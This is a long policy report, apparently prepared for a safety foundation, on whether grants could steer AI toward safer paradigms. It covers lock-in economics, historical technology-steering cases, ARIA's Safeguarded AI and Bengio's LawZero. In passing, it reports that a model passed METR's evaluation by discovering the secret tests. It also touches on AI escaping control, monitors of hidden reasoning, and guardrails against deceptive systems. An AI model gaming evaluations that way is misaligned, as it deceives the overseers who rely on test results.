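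Christiano's rule was that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus estimate of the risk. He thought publishing evaluations passed this test because he believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing the information. A plan to rush a paradigm probably wouldn't pass today, since those researchers don't agree on which paradigm is safest.

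## What decides which paradigm comes first

The foundation's grant is useful only if it changes p, the chance that the safer paradigm arrives first. Thousands of engineers, investors and customers also affect p, and most of them have good reasons to choose what others have already chosen. This can lead to lock-in, in which a technology stays dominant because its past adoption has made it cheaper or better than its rivals.

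### How a small lead becomes permanent

The standard model of lock-in comes from economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose research groups choose between building language models and building predictors, and half prefer each. A group gets a payoff of 10 from the kind it prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier group that chose the same kind, because earlier groups leave behind software, trained staff and published fixes. Puffert uses these numbers to explain the model in *Path Dependence*.

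If L groups have already chosen language models and N have chosen predictors, a group that prefers predictors compares 10 + 0.1N with 8 + 0.1L. It chooses language models when

L − N > 20

From then on every group chooses language models, whatever it prefers, so the lead only grows. Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead moves up or down by one at random, depending on which kind of group chooses next. One side wins after a little over 400 choices on average, and nobody can predict the winner from the groups' preferences.

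| Lead of language models | Chance that language models win | Subsidy needed to attract groups that prefer predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 10 | 75% | None |
| 50 | 100% | More than 3 per group |
| 100 | 100% | More than 8 per group |

If a funder offers a subsidy of 1 from the start to each group that chooses predictors, the predictors' chance of winning rises from 50% to about 75%. If the funder waits until language models lead by 100, the same subsidy changes nobody's choice. A subsidy above 12 would attract every group and eventually drive language models out. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance is on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies do nothing and large ones reverse the outcome.

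Everyone can also end up with the worse technology. Suppose language models give each group a payoff of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier group that adopted them, while predictors give 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier group that adopted them. Each group in turn chooses language models, although predictors would have been worth more to everyone after about thirty adoptions.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a company foreseeing this could sell predictors below cost at first and profit later. Investors in AMI Labs are making roughly this bet on LeCun's design. Puffert replies that people can rarely foresee how an untested technology will turn out. Foresight would also do less for safety than for performance, because most of the benefit of a safe paradigm goes to people other than its owner.

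The model leaves out a good deal. Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology and that adopters can't wait. He also noted that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. In AI, a handful of companies choose for most of the industry, so one company's decision may count as much as hundreds of ordinary adoptions.

### Why people keep choosing language models

Chips are the best-documented reason one paradigm comes before another. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the ingredients of modern neural networks by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications the networks depend on. Neural networks became widely successful only when researchers began using graphics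 chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Manufacturers now design chips for neural networks, which makes unusual architectures more expensive to try. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. The safe choice is therefore to speed up operations that everyone already uses. Capsule networks, an unusual architecture for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word.

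Success also leads engineers to fit new problems to the existing design. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how they adapted the transformer, a design built for language, to images and sound. They cut a picture, or a chart of a recording's frequencies, into patches and feed the patches to the transformer as if they were words.

Hardware explains the dominance of transformers better than that of the language-model paradigm. A Scientist AI predictor and LeCun's world model would both be large neural networks that could run on chips companies already own. A brain-like AGI might need only a single gaming graphics card, by Byrnes's estimate.

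The other advantages of language models are harder for rivals to copy. Most engineers now learn their skills on them. The models can learn from text that already exists, while somebody would have to build the contextualised dataset that Bengio's predictor needs. Companies also use the revenue from today's language models to train the next ones.

Companies also use language model agents to write and test the code for new language models. An agent that is good at programming could help any AI project, including a rival one, but the companies with the best agents can use them first and have the most computing power to run them. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) adds that firms adapt their working methods and skills to the agent platforms they already have, which makes software production tools another source of lock-in. Byrnes expects agents to matter less, and says in *Foom & Doom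 1* that language models will probably help people find the next paradigm, but only in the way earlier research tools have.

### The size of the gap

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have told investors about their capital spending for 2026. The total rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. By the end of October it was $720–740 billion, because Microsoft had trimmed its plans after delays by outside suppliers. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts the total above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago. Most of the spending is for AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, which cites The New York Times.

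The four companies' $730 billion is about 700 times the $1.03 billion of AMI Labs, the best-funded alternative the foundation has looked at. It is about 15,000 times the foundation's $50 million, which the four companies together spend roughly every 36 minutes.

This ratio is only a rough guide to the gap. AMI will probably spend its money over several years, which makes the real gap wider. But the companies' capital spending pays for buildings and chips, many of which they use to serve customers or rent to others. They could also use the same data centres to train a different kind of AI, so not all of the spending commits them to language models.

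The ratio matters most for a paradigm that needs enormous computing power. Byrnes guesses that his would need a thousandth of the training computation that companies were using for language models in 2022. He allows at most thirty person-years of research, which would cost $15 million at half a million dollars per person-year. If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train such a system once they knew how, and the big companies' spending would do little to protect their lead. By contrast, a predictor trained from scratch on most of the world's text would have to compete on roughly the same scale as a language model.

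The spending also depends on what investors expect. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the same four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. The companies' customers were more confident. None of the 180 senior technology executives whom PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

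### Whether another paradigm could take the lead

If language models lead because they are the best thing anyone can build with current knowledge, a grant to a rival will change very little. The record of rival architectures gives this view some support. Several, including RWKV and Mamba, perform about as well as transformers of similar size in many tests, but none has displaced transformers at the frontier. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of the alternatives, found that most frontier models still relied heavily on full attention, the transformer's way of relating every token to the others in the text. The alternatives have limitations that full attention doesn't, though hybrids have done well on phones and other small devices, where memory is scarce.

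But lock-in would produce much the same record. In Arthur's model, a rival that only matches the leader never displaces it, because the leader's users would lose the benefits of earlier adoption. The survey says that mature transformer software makes switching expensive. Similar results from different architectures may also mean that most of the improvement comes from scale, or that the architectures share a limitation that comes from predicting text with a neural network. If they share a limitation, their failure to beat transformers is weak evidence about a brain-like learner.

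Another argument against steering is that different people keep inventing the same things. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 design features that research groups in different fields invented independently at least three times. Attention has five independent origins, or four under a stricter rule that excludes those with a shared author. If attention was likely to appear anyway, the transformer's success depended less on luck, and withholding a discovery delays it less.

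The list covers only features that people invented repeatedly, so it can't show how many useful ideas occurred to just one group, or to none. The features are all components of neural networks, so their repeated invention is evidence about architectures more than about paradigms. Even an idea that several people discover may go unused for a long time. Hooker notes that researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in 1963 and again in 1976 and 1988, but neural networks didn't become widely accepted until the 2010s.

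Neural networks are also the best evidence that a poorly funded paradigm can win. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream AI researchers wrote explicit rules and facts into their programs, and they had programming languages suited to the work. Neural networks overtook that approach once they had suitable chips. Those chips came from the games industry, not from a plan to steer AI, so the case shows that a leading paradigm can be overtaken but not that a funder could have arranged it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

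A simpler objection to Byrnes is that if a much better paradigm existed, the companies spending billions on AI would have found it. He admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he gives wheeled suitcases as an exception. He also points out that mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. His best evidence is the human brain, which lets people found companies and invent sciences using a learning method nobody has worked out.

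The brain shows that another method exists, but that doesn't mean anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to discover how the cortex learns. So someone who expects language models to stall has no strong reason to expect a replacement within ten years.

If language models did stall, the companies that build them would have good reason to look for another paradigm, and they could move quickly because they already have the chips, engineers and customers. The moves to outcome-based training and to Astra's loops were changes within the language model paradigm, but they suggest that companies care more about performance than about any particular design. So the safest alternative would benefit from a stall only if it were also competitive.

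### Where a small grant could change the outcome

In Arthur's model, each additional adopter raises a technology's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points while the contest is open, and has no effect once the other side has won. Arthur therefore advised a government with a clear favourite to tilt the market towards it at the outset, and thought this would work best when the market was already close to settling on it. The foundation can't tell how close the contest is. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that language models have already won, it should expect an additional adopter to raise a rival's chance by only half a percentage point on average.

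This is a reason not to pay companies to use predictors instead of language models. A subsidy that persuaded one hospital to switch would barely change the software, staff and revenue that attract everyone else to language models.

Some contests are still undecided. Predictors, world models and brain-like learners have few users, so a grant could have much more effect on which of them companies would turn to if language models stalled. The grant would pay for a working prototype and people who know how to build on it, both of which would have to exist before the stall. If the fund managers are right and big companies cut their spending, good engineers may also be easier to hire for a while. Smaller decisions within the language model paradigm are also undecided, such as how many times a looped model may process each token before writing.

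Hardware is another place to intervene, because many research groups share it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Hooker wants to make it cheaper to try different combinations of hardware, software and algorithm. Neither is practical for the foundation alone, which could pay to develop perhaps one chip at the prices Hooker quotes. In 2020 she thought even the $1.5 billion that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had committed to microelectronics might be far too little, since hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop. More flexible chips would also help unusual designs that are dangerous, and the safer paradigms on the foundation's list mostly run on existing chips.

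Data and software are cheaper to share. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* notes that engineers can now convert some trained transformers into other architectures, such as RWKV, without retraining them, so the new design keeps much of the training that companies paid for. Bengio's suggestion of fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data would also reuse training done on the leading paradigm. The foundation could pay for that dataset and publish it, and a company could then try the method without giving up its chips, staff or current model.

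A predictor that checks other systems' actions would have an even easier start, because each new deployment of a language model agent would add a potential customer.

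## Past attempts to steer which technology wins

Governments and research institutes have often backed a technology in the hope that it would win, and some of these attempts are old enough to judge. For each one, it helps to ask who steered, what they favoured, how they did it, what they spent, what happened, and whether it would have happened anyway. Five cases are especially relevant here, two about AI and three about hazardous technologies that a safer or more convenient design could replace.

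### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer based on logic programming. A logic program consists of facts and rules, from which the computer derives conclusions. If it contains a list of people's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a user can ask for someone's grandparents without spelling out how to find them. MITI gave the work to a new institute, ICOT, which expected this kind of inference to be the core of future computing, according to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*. The engineers planned to speed it up by having many processors draw inferences in parallel.

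*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and employed about 100 young engineers. They built machines that ran at about the planned speed, roughly 150 million logical inferences a second. But the software for these machines hardly got beyond demonstrations, and the Japanese computer makers that had lent staff to the project lost interest. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations kept getting faster and cheaper, and customers could use them without learning an unfamiliar programming language.

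MITI was right that AI would need parallel processors, but the useful ones turned out to be graphics chips.

MITI's project affected what other governments spent, even though it didn't steer computing toward logic programming. In 1983 the American agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on projects such as a self-driving military vehicle. Britain started the Alvey Programme the same year, with £200 million from the government and about £150 million from industry over five years. At the exchange rates of the time, the two programmes together cost over three times as much as the Japanese project. Supporters of both programmes used the Japanese threat to argue for the money, though both governments had other reasons to want better computers and would probably have spent some of it anyway. Much of the AI work the programmes paid for was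 on expert systems, which apply rules written by hand. The Japanese project may therefore have mainly drawn more money into the family of methods that neural networks later overtook.

### Canada's bet on neural networks

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supports groups of researchers from different universities. In 2004 it accepted a proposal from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Neural networks were then out of fashion with most machine learning researchers. Reliable figures for the programme's budget are hard to find, but CIFAR mostly pays for fellowships and meetings, so the budget was probably tiny compared with MITI's.

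In 2012, a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students in Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the rest of the field soon adopted the approach. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, writes that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun came together at CIFAR in 2004 and that their joint work led to a number of advances. CIFAR goes further in *Our Story*, claiming credit for "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence".

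Funders tend to overstate what their grants achieved, and most of what the 2012 network needed came from elsewhere. The training method, the basic design and the chips already existed, and the million or so labelled photographs came from a project led by Fei-Fei Li in the United States. By 2011 a Swiss laboratory outside the programme was also winning image-recognition contests with neural networks trained on graphics chips. Deep learning would therefore probably have become dominant without the 2004 programme, perhaps a few years later.

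The best argument for CIFAR is that it kept a few people working on neural networks until chips were powerful enough, and their students went on to lead much of the field. But Hinton had already been working on the subject for decades. He told CIFAR that he came to Canada in 1987 partly because of an earlier fellowship, which may have mattered more than anything the institute did in 2004. CIFAR (2024) also quotes his old prediction that research on neural networks would "sooner or later" converge on the methods that evolution had found. If he was right, the institute could only affect when that happened.

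CIFAR had no influence over what companies did with the results. Hinton now warns that the technology could escape human control, and Bengio is trying to design a replacement for the systems built on it.

### How water-cooled reactors became standard

At a conference in Geneva in 1955, engineers were considering about a hundred kinds of nuclear reactor. By the next conference, in 1958, they were seriously considering only twelve (Di Nucci 2019, *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*). Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and all need a coolant to carry the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, while other designs use graphite, heavy water, gas or liquid sodium.

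The US Navy did most to favour light water. Admiral Hyman Rickover wanted a compact submarine reactor without hot sodium, which might explode, so he chose pressurised water. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, entered service in 1954. A second submarine had a sodium-cooled reactor that gave persistent trouble, and the Navy settled on water. By 1962 it had 26 nuclear submarines and another 30 under construction. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, to show that America led the field, Rickover had a design ready. In the BBC's *Fukushima*, the economist Robin Cowan explains that the government picked the design that worked.

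Public money then helped manufacturers build an industry around a reactor designed for submarines. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, spent $12.7 billion in 2010 dollars on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. Congress also capped reactor owners' liability for accidents after General Electric and Westinghouse, the two leading manufacturers, said they wouldn't sell reactors without such protection. From 1963 the two companies sold 14 plants at largely fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them. Electricity companies took the low prices as a sign that the technology was mature, and ordered another 44 plants without fixed prices in the next year and a half. By the time the first full-scale plants were running, customers had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity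 with very little information about its cost or performance.

Washington also promoted light-water reactors abroad. Its joint programme with Euratom, the European atomic energy body, offered cheap loans and deferred payment for fuel, but only for reactor types already well advanced in America. The programme sold only three plants, though it gave European firms licences and experience. Britain and France had developed gas-cooled graphite reactors, which could run on natural uranium, largely because they couldn't get the enriched uranium that light-water reactors need. France switched to light-water reactors at the end of the 1960s.

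Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to early adoption and heavy development, and notes that people consider them inferior to other technologies. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the US Atomic Energy Commission also paid for rival designs, which failed in trials. A sodium-graphite plant in Nebraska had so many equipment failures that the Commission dropped the design in 1964, and a fast breeder reactor near Detroit suffered a core meltdown in 1966. But these trials compared less developed designs with one that the Navy had been improving for years, so they don't show how the rivals would have done with the same support. Canada's heavy-water reactors have generated electricity commercially for decades, which suggests that at least one alternative was viable, but Britain's gas-cooled reactors were a commercial disaster. Naval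 and state support probably decided the winner, although some of the rivals were poor choices on their merits.

Light water was chosen without anyone establishing that it was the safest option for a large power station. Rickover considered safety only inside a submarine, and by the time regulators seriously examined the question, utilities had already ordered most of the plants. Still, the meltdown near Detroit is a reason to doubt that the industry passed over an obviously safer design.

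### Changing the fuel in research reactors

Scientists use small reactors to produce neutrons for experiments and to make medical isotopes. Most of those built in the 1960s and 1970s ran on highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Many used uranium enriched to about 93%, which is also suitable for a bomb. In 1978 the US Department of Energy started a programme to convert the reactors to fuel enriched to less than 20%.

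The engineers had to keep the reactors useful. A fuel plate of a given size needs a certain amount of uranium-235, so if the enrichment falls from 93% to 19.75%, the plate must hold

93 / 19.75 ≈ 4.7

times as much uranium in the same space. In practice it needs slightly more, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The programme therefore developed denser fuels. Where these worked, operators could keep the same building and most of the same experiments.

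America could also put pressure on reactor operators abroad, because it had supplied fuel for many of their reactors. A 1992 law barred exports of highly enriched uranium to operators who hadn't agreed to switch to low-enriched fuel once a suitable type was available. Congress later weakened the rule for makers of medical isotopes. The total cost of the conversions is hard to work out, because Washington paid for them through several successive programmes.

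According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 171 of the research reactors built worldwide had highly enriched cores, and operators had converted 71 of them. NucNet reports that the agency counted another 28 as shut down and 72 as still using highly enriched fuel. *The Final Stretch* (2020), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that 33 countries and Taiwan no longer have highly enriched uranium.

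The programme almost certainly caused most of the conversions, since converting is a lot of trouble for an operator and mainly protects other people. Some of the 28 closed reactors were probably at the end of their working lives anyway.

Progress slowed when the easy conversions ran out. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) found 74 civilian reactors still using the fuel or planning to, eight of them in the United States. The later count is almost the same, though the two may not cover exactly the same reactors. Many of the remaining reactors are high-performance machines, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, the Academies found that no existing low-enriched fuel could match their neutron output.

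The National Academies also explain why governments wanted to change the fuel rather than guard it better. Their experts think security is impermanent and may be imperfect, whereas material that nobody has can't be stolen. People who want safer AI architectures make a similar argument against relying on monitors and filters.

### Replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1985 to cooperate on the problem, and in 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, new data then showed worse damage than expected, and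 a 1992 revision required industrial countries to end almost all CFC use by 1996.

Companies weren't yet selling the main substitutes for CFCs when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and largely given up around 1980. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont was still telling Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Factories for HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigerators, opened around 1990. Chemists therefore already knew roughly what would replace CFCs when governments signed the treaty, which gave companies a reason to manufacture it. Governments allowed exemptions where no substitute was ready, as in asthma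 inhalers.

The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. The EPA, for example, prohibits Americans from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with those countries. Suppose a country would gain $10 million a year by staying out and continuing to sell CFCs, but would lose $200,000 a year in trade for each member country. With 30 members it loses $6 million and is still better off outside. With more than 50 it is better off joining, and once it joins, the trade loss grows for every country still outside. This is the same self-reinforcing process that produces lock-in, except that the negotiators set it up deliberately to favour the safer product.

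Poorer countries got money as well. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund compensated their producers for lost revenue and for closing factories early, according to C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (2015). China spent part of its share on a factory to make HFC-134a.

Steering mattered in the replacement of CFCs. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed when it seemed likely, which is hard to explain if the market was going to replace CFCs anyway.

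The treaty had some problems. HFC-134a doesn't harm the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs too. Some producers also cheated. Atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) describes how the episode exposed weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

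### What the safety successes had in common

| Attempt | Who steered | Main instruments | Did the favoured technology win? | Did steering cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming, from 1982 | Japanese government | $417 million for research | No | It raised rivals' spending |
| Neural networks, from 2004 | Canadian research institute | Fellowships and meetings | Yes | Probably only sped it up |
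| Light-water reactors, from the 1940s | US Navy and government | Naval orders, $12.7 billion for research, liability cap | Yes | Largely |
| Low-enriched reactor fuel, from 1978 | US government | New fuels, limits on exports | In most reactors, counting closures | Yes, for most conversions |
| Ozone-safe chemicals, from 1987 | Governments by treaty | Production limits, trade rules, compensation | Yes | Largely |

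The reactor fuel and the ozone treaty are the two cases in which people steered for safety and mostly succeeded. In both, the substitute did nearly the same job, a few organisations controlled supply, outsiders could measure whether someone had switched, and governments were willing to use their power. Light-water reactors also had most of these advantages, so these conditions seem to help people get the technology they want, whether or not it is safe.

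AI compares worst with these past cases on whether a substitute is available. Refrigerator owners hardly noticed the change of gas, but nobody could replace a coding agent with a brain-like AI that doesn't exist or a predictor that its designers haven't finished. A change within the language model paradigm is much closer to the reactor case. If companies kept their models' unwritten reasoning short, customers could keep using the models in the same way. The equivalent of the denser reactor fuel would be a design whose reasoning stays readable without costing more to run. Nobody has one that is clearly good enough, since looped designs seem to need much less computation. The most powerful research reactors were the hardest to convert, and the same may be true of the most powerful models, which matter most for safety.

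The number of producers is more encouraging, at least for now. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. But brain-like AGI would not be limited to a few producers if it needs as little computing power as Byrnes expects. DuPont could also make money from the substitute, which presumably made it easier to persuade. AI companies could also profit from a safer paradigm if it ran on their existing data centres.

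Differences between AI systems are harder to measure than those between nuclear fuels or refrigerants. An inspector can test the enrichment of a fuel sample, and the 20% line works even though a bomb doesn't suddenly become possible at that level. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air without the producer's permission. For AI, the closest equivalent to an enrichment figure is Redwood's measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. But a company might add loops to a model after an inspection, whereas a reactor operator can't re-enrich fuel without an industrial plant. The code that turns a predictor into an agent could also run on the customer's computer, where no inspector would see it.

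Governments have the power to steer AI but have so far used little of it to influence which designs are built. The reactor programme's export rule suggests one way to do so. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips could sell them on condition that the buyer avoids certain architectures. Limiting sales alone would only slow everyone down, because the chips can run almost any paradigm. Safety researchers still disagree about which AI paradigm is most dangerous, whereas there was much less disagreement about the danger in the earlier cases. Nobody disputed that highly enriched uranium could be made into a bomb, and DuPont changed its position within a year or so as the evidence about ozone grew stronger.

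### Why these cases may mislead

People write about attempts to steer technology when something dramatic came of them. Suppose governments and institutes made 100 such attempts and 20 succeeded. If historians remember all the successes but only a tenth of the failures, they will know of 28 attempts and see a success rate of 71%, although the true rate was 20%. Nobody knows the real numbers. The Fifth Generation project is a famous failure partly because it frightened other governments, and many quieter failures probably left little more than a final report.

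The four conditions have a similar weakness, because they come from only two successes. Any two successes share many features, some of which had nothing to do with the result. Both of these efforts also had strong American backing and took decades. Finding out which conditions matter would require studying many attempts that met them and failed, and others that succeeded without them. Neural networks won with hardly any government help, and the institute that backed them controlled nothing that a company needed.

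Comparisons within one programme are better evidence, because most other things stay the same. The research reactors faced much the same inspectors and pressure, and those that couldn't convert mostly lacked a suitable fuel. Under the Montreal Protocol, exemptions went to uses with no acceptable substitute. So the need for a working substitute is the best supported of the four conditions, and the one AI is furthest from meeting.

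A working substitute is also easier to recognise in hindsight. In 1982 logic programming looked promising enough to alarm the American and British governments, and as late as 2004 most researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. A committee picking a paradigm in either year on the best expert advice would probably have picked the wrong one.

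## Government and philanthropic money for alternative paradigms

Since 2024 the British, Canadian and German governments have all committed money to AI systems that they hope will be safer than ordinary language model agents, and an American foundation has promised more than a billion dollars for AI modelled on the brain. The British programme, the oldest of these efforts, has already changed course because language models improved faster than its director expected.

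### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple started Safeguarded AI at ARIA in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million. He originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas like power grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, which check an AI's proposed actions against a model of the world and a definition of acceptable outcomes.

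ARIA divided the work into three parts. Some teams would build tools for writing world models, safety specifications and proofs. A dedicated machine learning team would develop AI systems that could use the tools, and other teams would apply the results to real problems. On a power grid, for instance, the AI might propose a schedule for the generators and prove that no line in the modelled grid would overload. Ordinary software would check the proof before anyone followed the schedule.

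ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30% of its *Safeguarded AI* budget, for the machine learning team. According to the programme's funding page, the money would go to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, ARIA cancelled the competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements supported this. He now thought that many of the abilities he wanted the team to develop would "come online soon by default", and that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested cancelling, and the chief executive agreed.

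Japan's government let the Fifth Generation project run for its full ten years while ordinary workstations overtook its machines. ARIA reacted to a similar problem within about eighteen months and kept the £18 million, though several teams had spent months on proposals that it did not fund.

ARIA also cancelled the second round of its applications funding, which would have paid for AI that controls physical systems. The first-round projects continue. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original aim was to demonstrate a way of offering AI to customers that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. Companies have since done so, and ARIA now describes the hypothesis as falsified.

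This second cancellation is worse for anyone who wants to steer AI. Faster progress made safer products insufficient as well as making the dedicated team look unnecessary. A hospital that buys a system with a gatekeeper is no better protected from an attacker who rents a system without one. Nielsen's stability problem is the same, since a safe system doesn't stop other people from using unsafe ones.

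### Where the British money went

By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser. That month she published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in which she confirms that the £18 million has gone to the verification tools. She judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society harder to damage. In the terms of differential technological development, ARIA has moved from a safety technology, which modifies risky AI, to a defensive one, which limits the harm such AI can do.

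The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's main example in 2025 was a firewall, the software that decides which messages may enter a network. Power stations, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires, but many of their connections now run over the internet. An engineer can test a firewall on a million messages and still miss one that it wrongly lets through, whereas a formal proof covers every possible message.

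About a decade ago, a DARPA programme showed that verified software can withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, now runs ARIA. But proofs took so much work that people rarely verified large programs, and Ammann hopes AI agents can do most of that work. She cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The experiment supports Dalrymple's forecast about programming ability, though writing a program is easier than proving it correct.

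Under ARIA's current funding call, which opened in September 2026, teams will build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, using AI to help prove the software's main properties. A separate partner will attack each finished system. ARIA planned to notify the first applicants by 30 November, so nobody yet knows how well this approach works.

People will still have to specify what the AI should prove. A proof that a firewall blocks every kind of message on a forbidden list is of little use if the list is incomplete. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these specifications as AI does more of the proving, and ARIA is funding research on how people can write and check them.

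The tools work with any AI that can write proofs, so they resemble the design-neutral tests that did best for an undecided funder in the earlier example. They will also help the leading paradigm, because ARIA will publish them as open source and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train their models on them. A proof has to cover every case, so a model can't pass by discovering the secret tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win" because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. It is also capability spillover, since a safety programme will be helping companies build stronger language models.

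ARIA's experience is weaker evidence against funding a separate paradigm than it might seem. The £18 million was for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model, so the programme never tried to replace language models. Dalrymple's reasoning applies to abilities that leading companies have strong commercial reasons to develop anyway, and much less to features few customers demand. ARIA lowered its hopes for gatekeepers, for example, because agreement looked unlikely, not because companies had started building them.

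The decision also relies on frontier models remaining trustworthy enough to be useful. Ammann leaves open whether alignment methods will keep working through large advances in ability or a change of paradigm, and whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### LawZero

Bengio's plan is more ambitious because he wants to train a different kind of system. His nonprofit, LawZero, had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million when it launched in June 2025. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Schmidt Sciences; the Future of Life Institute; and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*). In August, LawZero (2025) announced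 a grant from the Gates Foundation that took the total past $35 million. It didn't disclose the size of the grant (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

Bengio didn't expect these sums to pay for a finished Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that he wanted to demonstrate the method and then convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. He considers that scale necessary because a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

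LawZero planned to start with open-source models, which is much cheaper than training from scratch. But those models have already learned from human writing in the way that worries Bengio, so an early demonstration could show that his training method helps, but not that the complete design would be free of goals.

In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), about six times what it had raised by August 2025. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to the Polish TVN24 report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero will hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and get its own computing centre in Canada. Nvidia had already donated computing resources in July.

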